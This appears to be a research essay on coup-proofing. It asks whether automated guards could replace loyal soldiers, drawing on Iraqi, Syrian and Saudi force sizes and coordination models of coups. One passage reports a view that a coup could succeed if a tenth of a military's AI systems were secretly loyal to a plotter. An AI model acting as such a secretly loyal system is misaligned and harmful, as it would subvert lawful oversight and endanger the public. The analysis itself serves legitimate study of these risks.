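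Replacing soldiers with machines would itself be dangerous. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, a review of the research, says that spending on soldiers makes them less willing to overthrow a ruler but more able to. Soldiers who expect him to cut their resources also have a motive to strike first. An army that saw machines arriving to replace it would have that motive while the new guard was still too weak to stop it. Sudduth notes that soldiers may also act on a mistaken suspicion, because they cannot see all of the ruler's plans. McMahon and Slantchev doubt that this happens often, since soldiers can usually see large decisions such as military budgets. Soldiers could presumably also see an automated guard being built.

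### Could the ruler hold the controls himself?

A defender of the automated guard can reply that the ruler need not appoint a controller. If the machines took orders only from him, a rival would have no commander to bribe.

This would deal with a commander who gave the machines new orders, but not with the people who could update, supply or disable them. Few heads of state could read the software in their weapons, so most would have to take an engineer's word that the machines accepted commands from nobody else, and take it again after every update.

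A ruler cannot always be available to command his guard. According to Quinlivan, when Hafez al-Asad fell ill in late 1983, his brother Rifaat commanded the largest force in Damascus, and Asad began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to succeed him. If Asad had been the only person able to command his guard, it would have had no commander while he was in hospital. If he had named someone to take over in an emergency, that person would have had a reason to cause one. Giving the ruler sole control would also mean that plotters had to capture only him.

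He could instead divide the controls among several trusted people, but this protects him against a coup only by exposing him to Paine's other kind of disloyalty, the refusal to defend him. Suppose three people hold keys to the guard, and each has a 10 percent chance of proving disloyal in a crisis, regardless of what the others do. If the machines act only when all three agree, the chance that the keyholders can turn them on the ruler is 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one will refuse to help defend him is 27 percent. If any one keyholder can command the machines alone, the chance of a coup is 27 percent and the chance that all three refuse to defend him is 0.1 percent. If any two are enough, each danger has about a 3 percent chance.

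The calculation that makes the two-key rule look reasonably safe assumes that the keyholders decide independently. In practice, people often abandon a failing ruler together, because each can see that the others are about to leave.

Shared control also depends on a history of trust. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that regimes founded by rebels tend to last because their leaders had to hand real control to top commanders during a long war. After years of dealing with one another, each side could believe the other's promises to share power, which eased the guardianship dilemma. A ruler who bought an automated guard would have no such history with the engineers who ran it.

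### Nazim Kzar's plot

The coup attempted in 1973 by Nazim Kzar, the Iraqi security chief, shows how far one trusted official could get. TIME's *The Plot That Failed*, a report from the time, describes how he invited the defence minister, Hammad Shehab, and the interior minister, Saadoun Ghaidan, to visit a new "research center" near Baghdad, where he had each of them locked in a dungeon. Their absence from the airport, where officials were waiting for President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr to return from Eastern Europe, helped raise the alarm. Kzar fled towards Iran with the two men as hostages, and helicopters tracked his convoy to within three miles of the border. He killed Shehab and wounded Ghaidan before he was captured.

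TIME could not say what Kzar had hoped to achieve. Saddam Hussein, then Bakr's deputy, told party officials that Kzar had planned to kill him and Bakr at the airport, according to the Wilson Center's translated transcript, *Saddam Hussein meeting the Revolutionary Command Council discussing the conspiracy* (1982). He said that Bakr's plane was late and that the leadership had, by accident, assigned a different security service to guard the airport. Either could have upset the plan. The archive dates the transcript to 1982, but in it Saddam speaks of the revolution's five years in power, which points to 1973.

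For a while nobody in the leadership knew what was happening. Saddam first heard that the two ministers had arrested Kzar, when in fact Kzar had arrested them. He would not go to the palace until he had telephoned to hear Bakr's voice. The leaders suspected Kurdish kidnappers until they worked out that Kzar was responsible, and the party then sent its armed members into the streets. TIME reported that the government executed Kzar and 21 others, while Saddam put the total at 36.

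Saddam named three security services and said Kzar ran only one of them, whereas Quinlivan describes Kzar as the regime's only security chief. According to Saddam, the other services had reported operations that Kzar denied carrying out. The leaders planned to call him to account for these but did not suspect a coup. Saddam had an interest in presenting the plot as impossible to foresee. Even so, his account suggests that having several services was not enough protection when the leaders trusted one chief too much to act on the others' reports.

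Saddam also argued that Kzar could never have kept power, even if he had killed everyone at the airport, because tank commanders would have told him that, if weapons decided who ruled, they had more of them. This was easy to claim after the plot had failed, but it plausibly explains why the army limited what a security chief could gain. Kzar had prisons, investigators and a head start, but no tanks. If he had controlled an automated army, there might have been no tank commanders to challenge him.

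### Many sellers and one buyer

Iraq built up overlapping agencies after the plot. One of them, the Military Security Service, was independent of the others and had about 5,000 people, enough to place agents at every level of the armed forces. Quinlivan compares such a system to a market in which many sellers offer "security services" to a single demanding buyer.

The ruler is the only buyer of the agencies' services, a position economists call monopsony, and such a buyer usually has more bargaining power than the sellers. If an agency asks for too much or reports too little, the ruler can give its work and privileges to another agency. This competition gives the agencies a reason to work hard as well as to stay loyal.

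Besides being expensive, such a market gives agencies a reason to exaggerate threats, because they compete to report them. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler is most likely to suffer a coup when he overestimates a threat and arms his general too well.

A ruler who bought his whole guard from one company, or relied on one team of engineers, would have nobody else's reports to compare with theirs. He could not credibly threaten to change suppliers, because he would be unguarded during the change. If the company were abroad, he might be unable to punish it for withholding parts or updates. In the worked example, removing the penalty raises the pay needed at p = 0.5 from 25 to 50.

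He could restore some competition by having two automated guards, each with its own controller. If each guard cut the other controller's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5, he would need to pay each controller 25, or 50 in all, compared with 85 for a single controller. He would also need two sets of engineers, suppliers and repair crews, so the number of people he had to trust would start to rise again. Two guards that used the same software or chips would not provide real competition, because someone who could tamper with the shared part could disable both.

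The controllers might also make a deal with each other. If they split the prize and their joint chance of success went back to 0.9, each would want 40, and the ruler would have to pay the two of them almost as much as he would have paid one controller. Two small teams of engineers could plot together in secret more easily than the chiefs of Saddam's agencies could, because those agencies had thousands of members and many informers.

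## The case that a small guard never held power alone

Both sides so far assume that loyal guards kept past rulers in power, but they disagree about whether machines could do the same without giving the ruler new people to fear. Another objection is that guards never kept rulers in power alone. On this view, a few brigades near the palace could protect a ruler because a much larger army stayed out of the way, ordinary police went to work, and money came in to pay them all. If so, the size of past guards is a poor guide to how many people a ruler needs.

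Roff raised a version of this objection herself when she accepted that leaders had always needed large bureaucracies. A fuller version can draw on Quinlivan's account of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria and on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing power*, a study of why some coups succeed and others fail. Both are about human soldiers, but they help explain what a small guard could and could not do.

### What a parallel force has to be able to do

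In Quinlivan's account, the parallel force only has to take on disloyal units near the centre of government, which is a much smaller task than winning a civil war. In the late 1990s Syria had nine regular armoured and mechanised divisions and only two parallel divisions. The nine would presumably have won a long war, but plotters control only the units whose commanders have joined them, and they need to succeed before everyone else decides what to do. The guard therefore has to fight only part of the army, for a short time, on ground it already occupies.

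Parallel forces consist mainly of ground troops because their task is to stop other troops from reaching the centre of government. Rulers take precautions with aircraft too. According to Quinlivan, fuel was commonly limited on Saudi air force training flights, which restricted their range. He adds that a guard must believe it can stand up to regular units, presumably because soldiers who expect to lose may not fight.

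A guard like this also lets a ruler keep a much larger regular army, because he can recruit soldiers he doesn't trust. The guard makes it safer to rely on these soldiers, who still do most of the work of defending the country.

### A passive army and an active police force

A ruler can survive while the army stays in its barracks, but not without the police. Quinlivan notes that desertion by the regular police has long been a sign that an insurrection is about to succeed, and that Leon Trotsky, a leader of the Russian Revolution, recorded it in the Russian capital in 1917.

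The police in turn depend on informers. Iraq's security agencies used cash, privileges and intimidation to recruit them throughout the population, both in groups the regime suspected and in groups it relied on. Few of these informers can have belonged to Saddam's loyal core, but without them the agencies would have known much less.

Saudi Arabia could be selective in recruiting its National Guard, which had to be ready for a crisis, and it drew on loyal tribes. But the regular police had to work every day from provincial and local offices, and the kingdom recruited them from the whole country.

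The Iraqi uprisings of 1991 offer some evidence that everyday administration mattered too. In the rebellious areas, the food distribution system collapsed, people used up their food at home, and many looted warehouses to survive. In Baghdad, which stayed quiet, the regime still supplied food, but it also had loyal troops and police there, so the comparison can't separate the effect of food from the effect of force. Quinlivan says the uprisings are still poorly understood.

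### Why a few units can settle a coup

Singh explains how a small force can decide who governs a large country. He interviewed participants in Ghanaian coups for about 300 hours and compiled a dataset of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so acts on what he believes they will do. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review of his book, contrasts this with the older ideas that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election, which the more popular side wins.

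In *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), a Democracy Paradox interview, Singh says that officers do not want to end up on the losing side and are also afraid of starting a civil war. Some say they backed the side that seemed to be winning even though they would have preferred the other. They fear an outcome like the Spanish Civil War, which began with a coup that neither succeeded nor failed outright.

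The stronger side can therefore lose. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book, Orbach (2017) retells Singh's account of the Soviet coup of August 1991. The plotters had far more force than Russian president Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters had no support and that their soldiers were abandoning them. Almost certain that their troops would disobey, the plotters called off an attack on the parliament, and the coup collapsed soon after.

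Suppose, as a made-up example, that a capital has 20 battalions. Two belong to the guard, two have joined a plot, and the commanders of the other 16 are undecided. Each undecided commander values being on the winning side at 1, being on the losing side at −3, and staying in barracks at 0. If he thinks the plot will succeed with probability p, joining it is worth p − 3(1 − p) to him, so he joins only if p is above 0.75. Without the guard he might put p at 0.8 and join, but with it he might put p at 0.6 and stay in barracks.

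The guard has then kept 16 battalions out of the coup without firing a shot. An outsider would think that two battalions had held the capital against 18 others, although they faced only the two that had rebelled. If a few of the undecided commanders joined the coup, the rest might raise their estimates above 0.75 and join too, leaving the guard to face 18 battalions.

A ruler's record of surviving coups can discourage plotters in the same way. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models officers who want to join a coup only if others join too. Once a regime has survived earlier attempts, they all know that it is fairly strong. They may then not rebel however dissatisfied they become, because each expects that nobody else will act. Someone who looked only at the guard might credit it with security that came partly from the ruler's reputation.

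An automated guard that simply followed orders would not stand aside because the ruler seemed finished, as a human commander might. The other commanders would know this, which might lower their estimates of p further. But unless the machines could defeat the whole army, the ruler would still depend on those estimates.

### How well the coordination account holds up

Singh's critics have mostly argued that he doesn't explain why officers expect one side to win. Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana and that Singh's data begin only in 1950. He thinks two earlier coup attempts show that ideology matters. In one of them, in Germany in July 1944, the plotters' claim that the whole army had joined them influenced many officers at first. Support fell away after the radio announced that Hitler was alive, because both sides believed that German soldiers would not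 turn against him while he lived.

In February 1936 more than a thousand Japanese soldiers under junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo. The emperor, whom many Japanese regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against them himself if the generals did nothing. The generals obeyed, and the Guard's strength seems to have had little to do with their decision, since even the rebels recognised the emperor's authority.

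Singh also thinks that civilians seldom affect the outcome. Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016) quotes him saying there is no reason to believe that military factions hold back when the public opposes them. Orbach responds with the example of the failed Turkish coup of 2016. The plotters captured a major television station, but President Erdogan addressed the country through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks.

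Another objection gives the guard more credit. De Bruin examined 16 coup attempts against rulers with rival forces, 12 of which failed. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, she found that the threat of resistance from a rival force mattered much more than the difficulty of organising a plot across separate forces. Members of a rival force have a reason to fight, because new rulers might demote or disband them. Beth Rabinowitz describes a related case in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In Ghana in 1967, plotters had gained control of outgoing messages, but mid-level officers loyal to the government still arrested them.

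Some members of a guard will therefore fight, but these cases do not show that a guard can keep a ruler in power alone. In Japan, Germany and Turkey, what officers or the public believed about the ruler influenced events as much as the units near him did.

### Revenue, patrons and allies

If Singh is right that public opinion rarely decides a coup, a regime's wider support matters mostly in the years that follow. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because dissatisfaction was so widespread. He says soldiers come from the society they govern and cannot simply force everyone to do everything if the country is visibly failing.

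Rulers can win many people's cooperation with money. Ibn Saud rewarded loyal tribes with gold and rifles long before anyone found oil in Arabia. Oil revenue later let the Saudi and Iraqi governments spend much more widely, and Quinlivan says both fostered a sense that whatever a person had was a gift from the regime. Both could also favour small groups that earlier governments had neglected, which broadened their support without making any of these groups strong enough to dominate. Quinlivan thought that if a foreign coalition tried to overthrow Saddam, holding the oil fields and promising them to a new government could be decisive. A larger Republican Guard would not have made up for the loss of the oil fields.

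Rulers without much oil may need money from abroad. Other Arab states subsidised Syria because it was on the front line against Israel. According to Singh, after the Cold War donors such as the United States, France and the International Monetary Fund often cut off money to countries where soldiers had seized power, which probably prevented some coups. A ruler who depends on such donors has to keep their support as well as his guard's.

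Saddam also had to ally with the tribes, although the Baath Party had opposed tribalism when it took power in 1968 and had tried to reduce the authority of tribal leaders, the sheikhs. By 1982 the regime was recruiting specifically from certain tribes for the Republican Guard, and after 1991 sheikhs swore loyalty on behalf of their tribes and controlled local militias. Quinlivan thought the regime could fall only if groups like these supported a successor.

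Comparisons across countries are consistent with this. Singh says coups rarely succeed in established democracies and are rare in established autocracies. The countries most at risk are those in between, such as dictatorships without a strong party, much legitimacy or a fully developed system of repression. But he says nobody knows which of these features protects a regime, so the pattern cannot show that a guard matters less than the other features.

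### Which jobs the machines would take over

If machines replaced only the guard, the ruler would still need a regular army that stayed in its barracks, police and informers who did their work, officials who collected and distributed revenue, and perhaps a foreign patron. The machines might make the army more cautious, but they would not pick up rumours in a market or keep a city supplied with food. They would save the ruler the trouble of finding loyal soldiers for a force that was already small compared with the rest of the state, so the objection holds in this limited case.

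If machines also did the work of the police and the administration, the objection would lose most of its force, since the ruler would no longer need the people whose cooperation made a small guard sufficient. If the machines also produced most of the country's wealth, he could draw revenue from them. He might still need a foreign supplier or allies abroad.

Writers who think machines could replace loyal guards differ in how much they claim. Arendt's exception covers only robot soldiers. In her Duck of Minerva post, Roff includes the police, militias and mercenaries, but she says little about the rest of the state. The commenter who proposed remotely operated riot-control robots claims less, but adds that with fewer officers to protect, a government could use more nonlethal force and avoid giving protesters powerful symbols.

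Kulveit and colleagues consider machines that take over ordinary work as well as enforcement. After giving the example of Ghana, Davidson tells Filan that sufficiently powerful AI might replace the other parts of society whose cooperation the soldiers had needed. He also thinks it would be enough for a coup if a tenth of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other nine-tenths had instructions to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

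China has extensively combined surveillance technology with police work, but it still needs a great many people. According to China Leadership Monitor, its system relies mainly on labour and organisation rather than facial recognition or big data. Local officials and informants still perform most surveillance tasks, such as checking the whereabouts of people on police watch lists. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) describes the formal security agencies as small and credits the system's effectiveness to a combination of labour-intensive tactics and advanced technology. This evidence covers only the tools China has used so far. Better AI could probably take over reading reports and matching records sooner than visiting homes and recruiting informers.

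The clerks and police officers who kept past rulers in office could also obstruct them. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that the friction of a large bureaucracy has historically limited what governments can do. Replacing these people with machines could remove that limit, but a ruler who automated only his guard would still face it.

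## How many loyal people past regimes needed

How many loyal people a ruler needs depends on what he needs them to do. To stop a coup, he needs enough armed men near the palace to fight the units that might join a plot. To hold down a hostile population, he needs police and soldiers wherever people live. He also depends on certain people, perhaps very few, whose defection would ruin him even if everyone else stayed loyal. A dictator's palace guard of 2,500 is only the force he keeps ready against a coup, though it can be mistaken for all the men he needs to rule millions of people.

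### Layer by layer in Iraq

The security forces of Saddam Hussein's Iraq are the easiest to count layer by layer, because exiles, foreign analysts and, after 2003, captured officials described them. These sources' estimates often disagree.

Iraq's innermost layer of protection was the Security Troops, an elite force whose main task was to guard the Baath leadership. The US Library of Congress's Country Studies volume on Iraq, from the late 1980s, puts their strength at 4,800. They were the most loyal soldiers in the armed forces and had proved their devotion to the party and to Saddam many times. Assassination attempts on the leaders usually killed some of the bodyguards, and the regime rewarded the survivors generously.

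A bodyguard has to be large partly because it is always on duty. Keeping one man at one post day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or at least four men working 42 hours each, and more are needed to cover illness, leave and training. A palace that needs 150 men on guard at any moment needs 600 or more in total. Gabon's Republican Guard has had about 2,500 members and has put about 750 of them on security duty each day.

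The next layer was the presidential guard, which in Iraq was the Special Republican Guard. Some of its battalions guarded Saddam's palaces, while others escorted him or stood ready for emergencies. It was generally the only part of the army that Saddam allowed in central Baghdad. Pike (1997), in *Special Republican Guard (SRG)*, puts its strength at about 15,000 at first and more than 26,000 later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq's Prewar Military Capabilities* gives about 15,000 for the period before the 2003 invasion, so the unit may have shrunk again, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

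Saddam kept the much larger Republican Guard outside Baghdad. *The Republican Guard, Al-Haris Al-Jamhuri* (Al-Marashi, 2003) estimates its strength at 60,000 to 80,000 men and describes it as a screen between the regular army and the capital. From there it could block a march on Baghdad, but its own units could not easily seize the city centre.

Other rulers gave their parallel armies larger or smaller shares of their forces. Quinlivan lists the ground forces of three countries in 1998. Saudi Arabia had eight National Guard brigades and nine regular ones, so the parallel force made up nearly half of its major units, not counting the Royal Guard regiment. Iraq had six Republican Guard divisions and 18 regular ones, a parallel share of about a quarter, not counting six separate brigades of special troops. Syria had two parallel divisions and nine regular ones, a parallel share of less than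 a fifth.

The security agencies were the last layer that Saddam chose with special care. The Federation of American Scientists lists 5,000 staff in the Special Security Service, which protected Saddam, 4,000 in the general intelligence service, 6,000 in military intelligence, 6,000 in the service that watched the army, and 8,000 in the General Security Service. According to U.S. News & World Report's *Iraq's Internal Security Network* (2003), the Special Security Service, which it calls the Special Security Organization, had 5,000 to 10,000 members, and the General Security Service used a vast network of informers to look for dissent among the public.

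The five agencies on the FAS list had 29,000 staff. With 26,000 in the Special Republican Guard and 60,000 to 80,000 in the Republican Guard, the total is 115,000 to 135,000 people, or between five and six for every 1,000 Iraqis in the late 1990s. This total mixes figures from different years and leaves out the regular police, the informers and the Fedayeen Saddam, a militia of about 40,000. But it's a reasonable measure of how many people Saddam paid specially to protect him from the rest of the state.

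### Guards in other countries

Few regimes had as many guards as Iraq. The table below lists 14 estimates of the size of guards and parallel forces, with rounded population figures for the same dates.

| Force | Date | Members | Main source of recruits | Inhabitants (millions) | Members per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praetorian Guard, Roman Empire | about AD 20 | 4,500–9,000 | Central Italy | 50 | 0.1–0.2 |
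| Presidential Guard, South Vietnam | 1963 | 2,500 | Regular army | 15 | 0.2 |
| Republican Guard, Congo-Kinshasa | 2007 | 10,000–15,000 | Reportedly the president's home province | 60 | about 0.2 |
| Presidential Guard, Central African Republic | about 2010 | 800 | The president's ethnic group and former rebels | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Security Troops, Iraq | late 1980s | 4,800 | The most loyal soldiers | 17 | 0.3 |
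| Republican Guard, Iraq | 1980 | 4,000 | Baathists, many from Tikrit | 13.5 | 0.3 |
| Revolutionary Guard Corps, Libya | about 2004 | 4,000 | Muammar Gaddafi's tribe | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| Presidential Guard, Comoros | late 1980s | about 500 | Comorians under about 30 Europeans | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| Special Republican Guard, Iraq | 1997 | 26,000 | Tikrit and other loyal towns | 22 | 1.2 |
| Republican Guard and Special Forces, Syria | 1998 | 20,000 | Largely Alawites | 16 | 1.3 |
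| Republican Guard, Gabon | about 2010 | 2,500 | Partly the president's ethnic group | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Republican Guard, Iraq | 2003 | 60,000–80,000 | Volunteers, mostly Sunni Arabs | 25 | 2.4–3.2 |
| Gurkha Reserve Unit, Brunei | 1990s | about 2,000 | Retired Gurkha soldiers from Nepal | 0.3 | 7 |
| Republican Guard, Iraq | January 1991 | 150,000 | Many communities | 18 | 8 |

The South Vietnamese figure comes from a CIA memorandum of August 1963, and the International Crisis Group made the Congolese estimate in January 2007. Most of the other figures are rougher, and some of the dates are approximate. Rome had nine praetorian cohorts at the time, but historians disagree about whether a cohort had 500 or 1,000 men. For Iraq in 1980 and Syria in 1998, Quinlivan gives only the number of brigades or divisions, so the table's figures are based on assumed sizes of about 4,000 men per brigade and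 10,000 per division.

South Vietnam and Gabon had guards of the same size, although South Vietnam had about nine times as many people. Congo-Kinshasa had about 35 times as many people as Gabon but only four to six times as many guards. If guards grew in proportion to population, the figures in the last column would be much closer together. A guard has to protect a palace, a radio station, an airport and a few road junctions, and even a very small country has those. Its size depends more on how many hostile battalions could reach these places in the first few hours of a coup than on population. South Vietnam's guard had ten light tanks in 1963 because it expected to face other soldiers with tanks.

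The number of men who actually defend a ruler can be even smaller. In 1960, about sixty guards held President Ngo Dinh Diem's palace against paratroopers until loyal units arrived. About sixty men also helped Ibn Saud recapture Riyadh in 1902, at the start of the conquests that created Saudi Arabia. Quinlivan calls them Ibn Saud's community of trust. They took one town, but to win and hold the rest of Arabia, Ibn Saud needed tribal armies, and he won many of his allies by marrying into their families.

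A ruler who trusts none of his countrymen can hire foreigners. The Sultan of Brunei employs Gurkhas, Nepalese soldiers retired from foreign armies. Published estimates of their number range from several hundred to more than 2,000. President Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea relied on several hundred Moroccan soldiers after he seized power in 1979. In the Comoros, the French mercenary Bob Denard and about thirty other Europeans commanded a presidential guard of several hundred local men.

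Foreign guards have no relatives in the local army and belong to no local faction. They would also find it hard to govern the country themselves, which makes them less dangerous than an ambitious colonel. But the ruler has to worry about their pay, contracts and home governments. In the Central African Republic, Congo-Kinshasa reportedly sent 300 Republican Guards to help President François Bozizé in 2012 and 2013, and Rwandan soldiers took over protection of a later president in 2016. A few hundred foreigners can replace a local guard in a small country, but no ruler in the table staffed his police with foreigners.

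The Comorian guard is also the clearest example of a few people controlling a much larger armed force. Thirty officers commanded about 500 men, so the president's safety depended mainly on those officers.

### How large a community a guard needs

A ruler who wants guards from his own tribe or sect can have only as many as it contains. Quinlivan worked out the limit from the ages of the population. In Iraq, men aged 20 to 39 made up 13.9 percent of all inhabitants. A unit of 10,000 men, roughly the number of lower-ranking soldiers in a division, therefore needs a community of

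10,000 ÷ 0.139 ≈ 72,000 people,

even if every man of that age joins. Some men will be unfit, some will have other work and some will dislike the ruler. If one in four joined, the community would need almost 290,000 people.

Saddam's tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, made up about 0.1 percent of Iraqis in the late 1990s. That would be about 22,000 people, including some 3,000 men aged 20 to 39. Those men could not have filled a brigade even if all of them had enlisted, and Saddam also wanted his relatives as security chiefs, governors and generals. The Saudi royal family, at about 0.2 percent of the population, could not have formed an army either. A ruling family or tribe can supply a guard's commanders, but the soldiers have to come from a larger group.

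Syria had enough Alawites to fill the regime's parallel forces. They made up 12 percent of about 16 million people and included some 220,000 men aged 20 to 39. Two parallel divisions of 10,000 men each would have taken about one in eleven of these men. The size of this pool is a large part of why the regime could staff its parallel forces so dependably with Alawites.

These figures overstate how many people a ruler can trust, because some members of a group may not be loyal to him. The Alawites had four large tribal confederations, and some of their sheikhs had followers of their own. During the 1984 power struggle between Hafez al-Asad and his brother Rifaat, the sheikhs of one Alawite group, the Murshidiyya, reportedly ordered their men to leave Rifaat's force. Asad could count on some unknown fraction of the 220,000, and a rival could draw on the same people.

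### How the Republican Guard outgrew Tikrit

Saddam Hussein came to need more men for Iraq's Republican Guard than his trusted group could supply. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute wrote in January 1991, during the Gulf War, that the Guard dated from 1963 and began as one armoured brigade in and around Baghdad. It was still no more than one large brigade when Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and Saddam did not send it with the invading army.

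Saddam changed his mind within weeks. Iraqi troops reached the Iranian city of Khorramshahr but could not drive out its defenders. The Guard and a special forces brigade took a rushed course in street fighting and helped take the city by 24 October. Even then, Saddam sent one unit back to Baghdad to protect the government.

The Guard had seven brigades by 1986, according to Quinlivan, although Country Studies counts five in 1987. In March 1987 Saddam met his commanders and senior party officials, reportedly because they feared that Iraq's defensive strategy would lose the war, and they decided to build a force that could attack. The Guard then grew to 28 brigades in six division-sized commands. Eisenstadt puts its 1988 strength at about 110,000 men, which is consistent with 28 brigades of just under 4,000 men each.

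Tikrit could not have supplied a Guard of 110,000 men. With Iraq's age structure, a force that size would need a community of about 790,000 people, even if every man aged 20 to 39 joined. The regime had to screen new recruits in other ways and offer them more reasons to serve. According to Eisenstadt, men from Tikrit and from Saddam's tribe still held a disproportionate share of officer posts, but that share fell as the Guard grew. These connections continued to matter most in the key commands.

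By January 1991 Iraq's Republican Guard had about eight divisions and 150,000 men. Sunni Arabs made up about 20 percent of Iraqis, so they had roughly 500,000 men aged 20 to 39, and a purely Sunni Arab Guard of that size would have needed almost a third of them. The regular army's officer corps, the Baath Party and the security agencies also recruited from this group.

Iraq also tried to recruit very large numbers of men without being selective. The Popular Army, the Baath Party's militia, may have reached 650,000 men during the war with Iran, or nearly 40 for every 1,000 Iraqis. They had little training and few heavy weapons, and they often collapsed when Iranian troops attacked. The regime even readmitted junior officers it had purged earlier. A ruler in an emergency can recruit hundreds of thousands of men, but he would not trust most of them to guard him personally.

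After the Gulf War, Saddam formed the Special Republican Guard from reliable men in the surviving Republican Guard divisions, to protect himself against the Republican Guard itself. Quinlivan dates this to soon after the war and cites a news report from January 1992, while Pike dates the unit's founding to March 1995. The earlier date seems more likely because the news report predates 1995, although Saddam may have reorganised the unit that year. The new unit recruited from Tikrit, Baiji, al-Sharqat and small towns near Mosul and Baghdad, whose clans had a reputation for loyalty.

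Its creation did not make the larger force safe. Al-Marashi reports that in June 1992 Saddam's security services stopped a Republican Guard brigade at Taji, north-west of Baghdad, from carrying out a planned attack on his headquarters. After American and British air strikes in 1998, Saddam promoted many officers from Tikrit to senior posts in the Guard, which annoyed other senior officers. By 2003 the Guard had about half as many men as in 1991. All were volunteers, and most were Sunni Arabs.

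The Saudi rulers avoided this problem by not expanding their forces. Despite many proposals, and several programmes to make the forces more effective after the Gulf War, neither the army nor the National Guard had grown when Quinlivan wrote in 1999. He suggests that the royal family may have feared what a more widely recruited army would do. He also suggests that Saudis with a warrior tradition looked down on regular military life. Saudi Arabia had American protection against foreign armies, which Iraq in 1987 did not, so keeping a small force was less risky for it.

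### How few can hold down a population

Controlling a population takes far more people than stopping a coup, and the number rises with the population. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) compared the number of police and soldiers that governments had used to keep or restore order. Quinlivan argued that this number depends mainly on how many inhabitants the forces must protect and control, and little on how many rebels they are fighting.

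The United States had about 2.3 sworn police officers for every 1,000 people. After the Second World War, the American force that policed most of the US zone in Germany had about 2.2, which was enough because its tasks were limited and the population was defeated and orderly. In the Indian state of Punjab, the government used 115,000 police and soldiers against Sikh militants among 20.2 million people, or 5.7 per 1,000. It needed that many even though its campaign was notorious for disappearances and summary executions.

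The British used about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants in two long conflicts. In Malaya in 1952, they had roughly 40,000 soldiers from Britain and the Commonwealth, together with Malay troops, 29,800 regular police and 41,300 special constables, among 5.5 million people. In Northern Ireland, they had about 32,000 soldiers and police among 1.6 million people. According to a 1995 written answer in the UK Parliament, Northern Ireland had 7.1 police per 1,000 inhabitants, almost three times the 2.46 in England and Wales. The army therefore supplied more than half of the combined force in Northern Ireland.

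Quinlivan's later article applied these ratios to Syria. With Alawites at 12 percent of the population, there are 120 Alawites for every 1,000 Syrians. Men aged 20 to 39 made up 11.4 percent of the population, and if Alawites had the same age structure,

120 × 0.114 ≈ 13.7 men

would be available for every 1,000 inhabitants. Adding men in their forties raises this to 18.4. So if every Alawite man between 20 and 49 had served in the security forces, Syria would still have had slightly fewer per 1,000 than Northern Ireland.

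Not all Alawites could serve. If one in four of the younger men did, Alawites would supply about 3.4 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, more than the American police had but far fewer than Punjab had. A regime like Syria's can therefore staff an ordinary police force from its own minority, but it needs recruits from other groups as soon as there is serious trouble. The table below applies the same reasoning to different levels of control, using Iraq's age structure.

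| Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | Where governments used this many | Group's share of the population if every man aged 20–39 serves | If one in four serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | United States | 1.7% | 6.6% |
| 5.7 | Punjab | 4.1% | 16% |
| 20 | Malaya, Northern Ireland | 14% | 58% |

At the highest force level, a group that sent one man in four to serve would have to be a majority of the population, so a minority regime facing a general revolt has to win over other groups, bring in foreign troops or use extreme violence.

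Military planners later adopted 20 per 1,000 as a common rule of thumb, but it does not deserve much confidence. McGrath's *Troop Density*, a US Army history that analyses seven military operations, argues that it rests on questionable assumptions. Quinlivan offered his cases as suggestive, and said that having enough troops was necessary for success but did not guarantee it. His cases were also mostly campaigns by democracies or outside powers. A dictatorship that has informers in every street and is willing to punish families may need fewer people in uniform, but it also depends on the informers.

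Dictators can also concentrate their forces in the capital. Baghdad had about 4 million people in 1991, so 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents would have required 80,000. Coalition intelligence in January 1991 put the garrison at two Republican Guard brigades, possibly four, and a mechanised infantry division that was still forming nearby. At 4,000 men to a brigade and 10,000 to a division, that is 18,000 to 26,000 soldiers, or 4.5 to 6.5 per 1,000 residents, not counting the police and the security agencies. That was enough while the city stayed quiet, but it doesn't show how many Saddam would have needed if Baghdad had revolted.

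### How few must never defect

The number of people a regime needs to stay loyal depends on which posts they hold and whether their subordinates would follow them, so it can't be worked out from the size of the guard alone. A guard of 2,500 can probably still function after losing 250 scattered deserters. But if those 250 men form the company at the palace gate and they open it, the other 2,250 may not be able to protect the regime.

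Saddam's regime had only a handful of loyal people at the top. The security and intelligence agencies coordinated their work in the National Security Council, which Saddam's son Qusay usually chaired. According to the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons programmes after the 2003 invasion, the council's members were two senior officials, Izzat Ibrahim al-Duri and Abd Hamid Mahmud, and the directors of the four main security and intelligence organisations. Any of the four directors could have done serious damage alone, as Nazim Kzar did in 1973, but by the council's time each had three rivals with reasons to expose him.

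Below the council were the officers who commanded troops. In the late 1990s the Special Republican Guard had thirteen battalions and the Republican Guard had six divisions, each with perhaps three or four brigades. These units had about forty commanders in total, each of whom could have taken a sizeable force out of Saddam's control. If soldiers always followed their commanders, these forty and the council would have been almost all of his loyal core.

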